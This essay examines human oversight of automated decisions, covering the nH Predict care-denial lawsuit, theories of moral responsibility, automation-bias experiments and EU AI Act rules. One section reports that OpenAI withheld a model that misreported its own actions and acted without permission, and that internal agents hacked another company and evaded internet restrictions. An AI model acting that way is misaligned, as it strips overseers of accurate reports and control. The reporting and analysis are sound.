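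Amber Lynch, a former coordinator, said that naviHealth fired her for missing goals that included the length-of-stay target. She had also missed deadlines for paperwork, so her dismissal alone is weak evidence of how strictly the company enforced the target. The internal documents that set out the target in writing are stronger evidence. If a nurse thought it unsafe for a patient to leave, a training document instructed coordinators to point to the comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the document was meant to elicit evidence from nursing homes, but asking that question assumes the estimate is correct until someone disproves it.

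In 2021, coordinators complained that doctors were ending payment for patients the coordinators had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. The coordinators knew these patients' files but could not overrule the doctors. If the doctors did not read the coordinators' notes, the people with the authority to decide lacked the coordinators' knowledge, much as Gaube and colleagues feared. naviHealth said it was not aware of these complaints.

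### Appeals and the lawsuit

Dolores Millam, another patient in Wisconsin, did have UnitedHealth insurance. After she broke her leg in 2020, the program predicted that she would need 15 days in a nursing home. The insurer stopped paying shortly after the 15 days ended, when staff still had to lift her with a harness. She lost her first two appeals, one of them to an outside reviewer, and stayed for nearly three months at a cost of almost $40,000. A judge then found that the insurer should pay for her treatment in full.

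The 90 per cent error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes from a lawsuit, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The lawsuit alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials would not have been checked in this way, and the patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than most. The figure also describes the insurer's decisions rather than the program's estimates, and a doctor could wrongly deny care after an accurate estimate or approve it after a bad one.

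Gene Lokken died after paying for nearly a year of care, and his family sued with other patients and families in November 2023. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the estimates. In February 2025, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, a judge ruled that federal law barred most of the claims but allowed two based on the insurance contract. UnitedHealth's insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the central question is whether the company used the program in their place.

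*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gives the patients access to documents about the program's purpose and use, coordinators' pay and performance reviews, and any oversight of the program by UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board. These could show whether the board received any accuracy test results and what it did with them. But UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code, rules or data, so the patients' experts may be unable to test the program themselves.

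The court also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it hired naviHealth and began using the nH Predict program in 2019. Because both changes happened at the same time, this comparison cannot separate the effect of the program's estimates from that of naviHealth's staff and rules.

UnitedHealth Group (2026) again denied the main allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed in September. The court had not yet decided whether the patients could represent everyone in their position. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) had given them until 31 December 2026 to request permission and expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. Both dates could move, because at a September hearing she extended another deadline and told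 the parties to propose changes to the rest of the schedule.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

Walter's doctor had no published test of the estimate's accuracy, but OpenAI had test results before it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article republished by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

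Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools and services when that might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks on its own, and less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness.

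Jain described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and giving up too easily. In signal detection theory terms, a model needs a threshold for deciding when to stop and ask. If developers only raise the threshold, the model will finish more tasks but also overstep more often. To improve on both, it has to become better at recognising which actions need permission. The two changes Jain described are consistent with a higher threshold, though she did not say what caused them.

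OpenAI had commercial reasons to release the model. It gave up a more capable product the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new ones. But it also had unusual reasons for caution. That summer, hundreds of its internal agents had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. In the week before the announcement, OpenAI said it had paused training on its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, adds that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had recently supported slowing down AI development. The test results alone may have been enough to stop the release, but they might not have been in a year without these other events.

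Outsiders can't judge how close the decision was. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet" the company's bar, but neither news report gives the model's scores or the level of the bar. Neither identifies who made the final decision, so it is unclear whether Jain could have stopped the release herself or only advised someone who could. A safety team that can only advise depends on managers, who may weigh a similar result differently for a future model. Staufer and colleagues' questions about who ran a test, how, and who checked it would be just as useful for a refusal as for an approval.

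A model may behave better than it would in ordinary use if it detects signs that it is being tested, so good results are harder to interpret than bad ones. This makes OpenAI's decision easier to defend, because the tests found problems whether or not the model detected such signs.

The decision also covered only public release. According to the Wall Street Journal, many of the known security incidents with AI agents involved internal OpenAI models that the company had never planned to release. A strict release test would not have prevented those incidents, because the agents caused harm during the company's own testing or use. OpenAI has since introduced a monitoring system to catch misbehaving agents sooner, and says the system took no more than 15 minutes to flag the agent that got around the internet restrictions. To control this risk, someone would need to receive such warnings and have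 the authority to stop an internal model, whether or not a release is planned.

### Finding the cases that nobody reported

Case reports can show how a failure or a refusal happened, but not how common either is. In these cases, sub-postmasters sued, Walter and Millam kept appealing until they reached a judge, and OpenAI chose to announce its decision. If a patient accepts a wrong denial, or a manager approves a model despite a poor result and nothing happens, there may be no report.

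An insurer could find out how often its denials are wrong by having independent doctors, who have not seen the estimates, review a random sample. A sample of 400 denials would give the error rate to within about 5 percentage points, far better than an estimate based on appeals from 0.2 per cent of patients. AI developers release too few models for such a sample to be informative. Instead, they could publish the test results and the name of the person who made the decision for each model they consider releasing, including those they approve.

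## Arguments and experiments on the overseer's responsibility

If a company publishes the name of the person who approved a model, outsiders learn whom to ask about the decision but not whether that person deserves blame if the model causes harm, because a signature can serve four different purposes.

When Unica signs off on Alexa's score, her signature may cause the rejection, if the university sends no rejection letter without it. It may fulfil a duty of her job, such as deciding every case by a deadline. It may make her answerable, so that Alexa or the university can demand an explanation from her. And it may make her blameworthy, meaning that she acted wrongly and has no good excuse.

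One of these kinds of responsibility can be present without the others. If the university sends the letter after 24 hours whether or not Unica has signed, her signature does not cause it to be sent. Sub-postmasters had to answer for the shortfalls that Horizon reported, but they could not inspect the software and were not to blame for its errors. An organisation can make almost anyone answerable by collecting their signature, but whether that person is also blameworthy depends on what they could have known and done.

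### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility. The control condition requires that the person could have affected the outcome, and the epistemic condition requires that they could know enough about what they were doing. Sterz and colleagues build on both in their account of effective oversight. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risks and ask what a person needs in order to do that.

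| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real ability to change the system or its effects | The stop button does not work |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it | A warning leaves only a few seconds to understand the problem |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an available action and carry it out | Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that nobody could stay attentive |
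| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risks, with due regard for other people's interests | A racist overseer overturns the high scores of applicants of colour |

According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and effective if they also have fitting intentions. A racist overseer who meets the first three conditions is therefore fully responsible for the harm he does but useless as a safeguard. A well-meaning overseer whose stop button is broken lacks causal power, and so is neither effective nor responsible. If this is right, when a university gives Unica no time or authority, she can't prevent unfair decisions and the university can't fairly blame her for them.

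Good intentions can also fail when an overseer's duties conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must prevent unfairness in hiring and invite only the best candidates. These tasks conflict if the only remedy for an unfair score is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

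The definition requires a responsible person to have sufficient knowledge, which is a problem when someone chooses not to know. An overseer who approves 500 outputs without opening a file lacks that knowledge, so her laziness would excuse her from responsibility for the errors. The usual solution is to ask what she could have found out with reasonable effort, or to trace the blame back to an earlier choice, such as skipping the files or coming to work without sleep.

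### What the monitor adds to Unica's responsibility

Biewer and colleagues base their claim about responsibility on the epistemic condition. They argue that others usually cannot hold Unica responsible for unfair results as long as she has no insight into how fairly the software scores people. The monitor gives her some of the missing knowledge.

This may excuse too much. A driver who drives fast in thick fog is responsible for doing so because she knows she cannot see whether anyone is on the road. Unica also knows she cannot check the software. If she is free to refuse her sign-off or demand a test, she is responsible for the risk of approving scores blindly, even if she could not have foreseen the unfairness to Alexa in particular. If she would lose her job for refusing, much of that responsibility passes to the people who put her in this position.

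Unica can also be blamed for more when she has better information. Without the monitor, she has a fairly good excuse for rejecting Alexa, since she can't see the problem from the file. Once she has seen an almost identical applicant with a much better score, she needs a reason to let the rejection stand. If the monitor finds nothing and the score turns out to be unfair, she has only a partial excuse, because she ought to know that the search can miss things.

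The argument was meant to make Unica responsible in more than name, so wider blame is not a flaw in it. The blame becomes unfair when the university gives her warnings but no time to act on them. Checking 300 flagged files at ten minutes each would take her 50 hours. If she has one working day, the records will show that she ignored most of the warnings, and she will look more careless than an overseer who received none.

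A single fairness score doesn't give an overseer enough knowledge, because it doesn't show which of the two applicants' scores is wrong or whether something justifies the difference. According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer also needs to know how she can intervene and what would happen if she did, and sometimes needs to understand the social background. Biewer and colleagues accept that Unica may need more information to resolve a case, and claim only that the monitor improves her knowledge.

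For the 4,093 applicants without a flag, the improvement is small, because Unica knows only that a search of limited length found no breach of a contract that other people wrote. If the contract is too lenient, those people bear some of the responsibility for the unfair scores it lets through. According to Sterz and colleagues, several people can be responsible for the same risk, provided that each had the power, knowledge and self-control to reduce it. On this view, they don't split a fixed amount of blame, so the university can't reduce its own blame by appointing more overseers.

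### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Andreas Matthias generalised the worry about black boxes in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which discusses machines that keep learning while people use them. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, so neither has enough control over it to be responsible for its behaviour. The machine is not a moral agent either, so there may be nobody to justly blame if it does harm.

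One reply is that people can foresee that a machine will make mistakes without being able to foresee which ones. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program with a known error rate can be responsible for choosing to accept some errors. Audit results strengthen this reply because they give the buyer specific knowledge of a danger that would otherwise be vague. But if a system causes a kind of harm that careful testing would not have revealed, nobody may be to blame.

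In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish warns that human operators can take the blame for failures over which they had little control. She compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

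Experiments on public opinion give this idea some support. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* asked people how responsible a driver, her car and its manufacturer were for an accident, and whether the driver could have taken control in time. People blamed drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held the supervisor of a supervised AI system more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They also blamed everyone else connected with the system less when it was supervised. Shifting blame to the supervisor is reasonable if she could really intervene, but a company could also reduce its own blame by employing a supervisor who can't.

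People take a lack of control into account when they are told about it. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* gave each of 300 people an account of a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the human's responsibility at 5.6, 4.4 and 3.9 on average, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. The accounts described how much authority the human had, so participants may largely have been responding to that. After a real accident, outsiders often learn the operator's name before they learn what she could have done. An organisation that wants to treat its overseers fairly should therefore record how much time, information and authority they had, as well as what they signed.

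### Looking beyond the person who signs

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts of the situation. Their tracing condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

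Unica's software fails the tracking condition in Alexa's case, because a difference of one place in a university ranking is not a good reason for such a large difference in scores. The monitor can detect some such failures. The university might still meet the tracing condition without Unica, for example if an engineer understands the software's limits and accepts responsibility for its effects.

This account helps when no single person at the end of the process could have prevented the harm, but people disagree about which reasons a system should respond to, as they do about fairness contracts. Finding one person who meets the tracing condition also doesn't settle how much blame that person deserves compared with the manager who bought the system or the engineer who built it.

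Ben Green is more sceptical of relying on overseers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. The policies can therefore make a flawed system seem acceptable, since an agency can point to the person checking the outputs instead of fixing or abandoning the system. Green wants agencies to first justify using an algorithm, then show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

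Sterz and colleagues agree that the evidence is mixed, but they point to cases in which people successfully found a system's errors and to research on the conditions that help them do so. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who overruled many scores that were too low, are another example. However, researchers studied those workers only after the software had been in use for some time, and Green wants evidence beforehand. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose could guide the tests Green wants, and neither side would have a reason to keep overseers who failed those tests as a safeguard.

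In the opinion article *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) adds that oversight depends on how people work together and not only on one overseer and her screen. Professionals learn from colleagues, developers and the people affected by their decisions. Banks worries that a confident-looking AI output will give them less reason to ask a colleague. Unica might judge Alexa's case better after a short conversation with a professor who has taught graduates of both universities, and no fairness score could replace that conversation.

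### Not looking, and following the machine anyway

In Skitka's first flight experiment, some students may have followed wrong instructions without looking at the gauges, while others may have looked and trusted the aid anyway. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that this difference matters morally. They define weak automation bias as following a system's cue, or its silence, without consulting accessible evidence against it, and strong automation bias as following the cue despite having considered such evidence.

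Evidence counts as accessible if someone with the right expertise for the job could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. An overseer whose workload makes checking impossible, such as one who has a day to check 300 flags, is therefore not biased in this sense, and the fault lies with the workload.

As an example of weak automation bias, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulator. On simpler tasks, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with no advice, partly because the students looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues consider such behaviour negligent in high-stakes work, because the person could have known better and had a duty to check.

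The clearest evidence that people sometimes follow advice they believe to be wrong comes from a game in which participants decided whether to cooperate with another player after seeing that player's past choices. Among those who had judged the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 per cent when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. The participants were not professionals with a duty to anyone, so the experiment shows that strong automation bias exists but not how common it is at work.

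Jovchevski and colleagues object to strong automation bias because the person gives up her own judgement. They do not regard it as simple carelessness, since she has looked at the evidence. A doctor who discharges a patient despite two warning signs might say that the system is usually right, but that is not a reason specific to this patient. In their view, organisations keep a person in such decisions so that somebody weighs the reasons in each case. They consider an error of this kind more troubling than the same error by a fully automated system, because the person was there to prevent it.

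This seems too strict for some jobs. Most radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI's predictions, and a patient may prefer a correct diagnosis to one the radiologist reached independently. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational, especially when it is far more reliable than people and they cannot check its output. The decision is hard when the overseer has some evidence of an error but also good evidence that the system is usually better than she is.

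When an overseer defers to an automated system, a bad outcome is a poor guide to whether she is to blame. In one experiment, 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance. In 67 of these, they gave up their own earlier estimate for the AI's, which improved the result 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 as automation bias, but the experts did not know at the time whether a change would improve the estimate. If an expert changed two estimates for the same reason, it would be odd to blame her for one and not the other.

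Another of their examples suggests a better criterion, which is whether the overseer has a specific reason to distrust the system in the case at hand. A loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. An AI system rates her as high risk. He knows that its training data contained too few people with such incomes, but he follows it because it has usually been right. His lack of confidence does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust the rating.

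An audit result can provide this kind of reason. If the officer knows from a report that the system often fails for people with irregular incomes, he can't excuse himself by saying that it works well in general. Knowing only the overall error rate would not have the same effect.

People may also follow a system out of fear. Jovchevski and colleagues mention American doctors who risk a reputation for overprescribing, and even their licences, if they depart from the NarxCare program's recommendations. The researchers do not count this as automation bias, because the doctors may not trust the program at all. The same would apply to a naviHealth coordinator who stayed close to nH Predict's estimate to keep her job. She may still be to blame for a bad decision, but much of the blame belongs to whoever set the target she had to meet.

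Jovchevski and colleagues discuss tools meant to counter automation bias by making people stop and think. A "reflection machine" presents questions, such as what else might explain a patient's symptoms. A "defeater" shows evidence that the system's output may be wrong, much as the monitor does when it shows Unica a constructed applicant. They acknowledge that people may answer the questions mechanically or ignore the evidence if there is too much of it.

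### Feeling responsible for a drone

People can feel more or less responsible than they actually are. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a computer can weaken a user's sense of moral agency. A person might then feel innocent despite having the power and knowledge to prevent harm. The reverse also happens, as when a driver feels guilty about an accident that nobody could have avoided.

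In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to this feeling when an AI system limits an overseer's choices. Their 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. Each flight had a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds after the problem arose, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

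A simulated AI system left all six actions available to one group. For the other groups, it blocked the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. It never blocked the right action in the first nine flights. Every action in the last flight led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash.

Afterwards, participants with only one permitted action felt less responsible than those in the other groups. They also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among participants with two, four and six actions. Accuracy in the first nine flights was higher with one action than in any other group, and did not differ significantly among the rest.

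The accuracy of the one-action group reflects the AI system more than its overseers, who could only press the one available button. More surprisingly, people with two actions did no better than people with six. Faas and colleagues note that the system always removed the most unsuitable actions first. Participants with six actions could perhaps reject those themselves, which would leave all three groups with much the same difficult choice.

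Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which a similar approach also improved accuracy. In that research, a program proposed a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum chance of including the right one, and a person chose among them.

But the last flight shows why felt responsibility is a poor measure of actual responsibility. Nobody in any group could have prevented that crash by choosing a different action, yet people with two or more actions felt more responsible than people with one. Some of them may have been thinking of earlier crashes, since they had made more mistakes and answered the questions only at the end. Still, a designer could exploit this result by adding a second button that makes no difference. Faas and colleagues warn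 against such pseudo-choices, which would make overseers feel responsible without giving them the control that responsibility requires.

The option to reject every action may also have been a pseudo-choice, because rejecting them all probably could not save the drone. Even people with one permitted action rejected it in only about 3 per cent of their decisions. Accepting it was sensible for nine flights, in which the permitted action was always right. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would do an overseer's job of noticing when the AI system blocks the right action and leaves them a wrong one.

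Participants considered the AI system about as responsible as its developer. Most philosophers deny that such a system can be morally responsible. Faas and colleagues fear that an overseer who thinks of the system as a moral agent may assume it has already considered what is right, and so not do so herself.

### Whether accountability makes people check

Organisations often tell employees that they are responsible for checking a system's output, hoping that this will make them more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Jovchevski and colleagues report that students in the study made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable only for a separate tracking task. The students seem to have directed their effort towards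 whatever they expected to answer for.

A 2023 experiment on recruitment, *Check the box!*, had a less encouraging result. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could find these errors only by opening more detailed pages.

One group received basic instructions. Another group also read that such systems make errors and that checking was essential. A third read that data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to explain their reasons afterwards.

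The third group reported a stronger sense of responsibility but did not check significantly more than the group with basic instructions. People who had read about errors checked more by some measures. For the first job, they opened an average of about 15 of the most detailed pages, compared with 8 in the basic group. Neither message led to better choices, though people who had read about errors rated their own decisions more highly than the basic group did.

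There was little room for improvement, because every group picked more than four of the five best applicants on average. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. Students in a laboratory may expect the researchers to judge them, so those in the basic group may already have felt responsible. The message about the law also told people that they had to verify the assessment, but not what a good check would involve.

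*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a more successful experiment, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when they were accountable for their performance. The study was small, but it fits the earlier finding that accountability helps when people know what they will have to answer for.

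In simulated flights, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also links this feeling to more checking and fewer errors among both students and pilots. This does not prove that the feeling caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. In that case, telling pilots to feel responsible would change little.

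Accountability can even make oversight worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that if people must file a report when they override a system but not when they agree with it, they may accept an output they doubt because they are not sure they could justify rejecting it. The university could avoid this by asking Unica to briefly explain a random sample of all her decisions, including the scores she let stand.

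## Laws and rulings on what counts as human review

The law may require the university to give Unica certain information and powers, regardless of what she deserves morally. It may also treat a decision she signed as automated if the score effectively settled it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, divides duties between a system's provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Many of these duties concern "high-risk" systems, including software for university admissions, recruitment and credit checks. In Unica's case, the vendor would be the provider and the university the deployer.

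Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to do five things.

| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean for Unica |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions | A description of the applicants for whom its scores are unreliable |
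| Remain aware of automation bias | A reminder that she may accept scores too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 38 predicts |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | A way to keep Alexa in the running |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A way to halt the scoring of all 4,096 applicants |

A fairness monitor could help with the first and third of these, but Article 14 does not require one. A vendor might try to comply by supplying a manual that gives overall error rates, which do little to help people recognise a particular error.

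The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may act on a match only after two competent people have separately confirmed it, unless this requirement is disproportionate under the law for police, border or asylum work. A second person adds less protection if both reviewers see the system's answer before they compare the faces, because a wrong answer could sway them both.

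The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The university would have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The article does not mention time, but an overseer with one working day for 300 flagged files hardly has the necessary support. The university would also have to tell applicants that it uses the system. If it had reason to think that the system presented a risk even when staff followed the instructions, it would have to suspend the system's use and inform the vendor and the authorities. Several hundred flags from Unica's monitor could well be such a reason.

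Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short for an applicant who discovers a year later that a score was wrong.

### When these duties apply

Neither article is binding yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
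|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as education, recruitment and credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use or on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest for older ones |

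The exemption for older systems covers every copy of a model, so if the vendor lawfully sells one copy of its scoring software before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private universities without meeting the new requirements. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns, possibly including ones that would make the scores fairer.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies should not count on another delay.

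Since February 2025, providers and deployers have also had to take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 amendment clarifies that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding, so a university could comply by offering Unica a course that teaches her little about her own software.

The amendment also makes some audits easier. Deployers of high-risk systems may now, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct certain serious biases and other data would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. This could help the university compare groups of applicants, but the amendment does not require it to do so.

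### Who has to deal with automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider to make overseers aware of that bias, although the provider controls only some of the causes. The vendor designs Unica's screen and writes the instructions, but the university decides how many files she gets, how it trains her and what happens to her if she is slow.

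Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14. On this interpretation, an overseer lacks the necessary training and support if the deployer has done nothing about the causes of automation bias within its control. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias, so a deployer could argue that only the vendor has a duty to address it.

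They also expect some providers to address awareness just by adding a notice. The experiments give little reason to think a notice would be enough. In *Check the box!*, for example, a warning about errors led to some extra checking but not to better choices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act can be read narrowly or broadly. Its provision on automation bias requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it, but the article also requires oversight to be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier think the effectiveness requirement should determine the reading, so that a provider has to check whether its measures work.

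The Act names over-reliance but not under-reliance, which gives providers a reason to design systems that encourage people to reject outputs too readily. If Unica overturned more scores that were sound as a result, the university would pay for the extra work and some applicants would lose places they deserved.

Proving a breach would be difficult. One wrong decision rarely shows automation bias, since Unica might have made the same mistake without the software. Repeating her work as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records, including the time spent on each decision. A quick decision isn't always a sign of automation bias, though, since it may be sensible to spend little time on an output that is very probably right.

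The duties could also not apply at all, because Article 6 exempts some systems from the high-risk category. One example is a system that is not meant to replace or influence, without proper human review, an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that such a system may influence people anyway, and that the provider itself judges whether the exemption applies. The gap is smaller for software like Unica's, because the Act always treats systems on its list of high-risk uses as high-risk if they profile people.

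### False assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data and will also supervise their use of AI under the AI Act. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) sets out common assumptions about oversight and describes cases where they proved wrong.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| A decision is not automated if a person makes it | Police in Durham, England, had the final say on suspects but often followed a program's prediction of whether they would reoffend |
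| Overseers have the authority to decide | In 2020, an algorithm gave about 40 per cent of British students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and an external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used it |
| Overseers can override the system in practice | Advisers in Polish job centres could change a program's classification of job seekers, but they were overworked and poorly trained, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes |
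| Overseers can make up for a bad system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge it |
| Overseers want to prevent harm | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients automated debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume |

These cases show that each assumption can fail, though some cases fit their assumption better than others. The Durham officers may often have agreed with the program for good reasons, so frequent agreement does not prove that they deferred to it. The British advisory group was not there to review individual grades. Some Robodebt employees may have had good intentions but, like the naviHealth coordinators, feared missing their targets. If so, the remedy was to change the targets, and ethics training would have achieved little.

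The Polish case is the most useful for the university because the advisers had formal authority. An auditor who looked only at their job descriptions or the software would have found a working override. The auditor would have had to ask how often advisers used it, and what their managers thought of those who did, to discover that it hardly worked in practice.

The EDPS also rejects the assumption that a system will hand over control when it can't handle a case. The system may not detect that a case is unusual, or may have no way of passing it on. The EDPS suggests that software for welfare claims should alert an employee when, for example, a person's income records contradict each other. Such a rule helps only with difficulties the designers expected.

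The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it made the decisions itself. The EDPS paper is not a legal interpretation, but the advice is sensible. Following it, the university would test the scoring software as thoroughly as if nobody were going to check the scores.

### Testing whether oversight works

To enforce Article 14, an inspector would have to find out whether Unica can really oversee the software. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test this.

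A checklist takes fewer resources. An inspector could ask whether anyone has told Unica about automation bias, whether she has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. All the answers could be yes even if she approves every score without reading the file. More items would help, such as a limit on how long she works without a break, but the list could grow indefinitely. It is also unclear how often an inspector should repeat the checklist.

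The alternative is to watch overseers at work and measure whether they notice wrong outputs, correct them and stop the system when necessary. This tests what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes time and people who know how to run such studies. The result may not apply to another workplace, or to the same one after a software update or a change of staff. When outputs are judged for fairness, people may also disagree about which ones were wrong.

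Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but it would miss the Polish job centres if their checklist gave a clear and reassuring result. Testing a random sample of workplaces, including those with perfect checklists, would be a better safeguard.

The university could test Unica's oversight fairly cheaply by planting applications with scores that everyone agrees are wrong. If it planted 40 and she corrected 30, her hit rate would be 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 60 to 86 per cent. To interpret this, the university would also have to measure how often she overturned sound scores. The Act sets no minimum for either rate, so even a good measurement would not settle whether her oversight was effective enough.

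Technical standards could provide more detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard on human oversight. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard can be presumed to comply with the Act. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, lists a draft published in August 2026 and open for public comment until 7 October.

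Laux and Ruschemeier want such a standard to refer to the latest research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep their methods up to date. They would also like it to cover deployers. But according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026), the standard is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. If the final version keeps that focus, the university may have little guidance about Unica's workload, even though a vendor will have detailed guidance about her screen.

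### When a score is already a decision

European data protection law instead restricts decisions that a machine has in effect made. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

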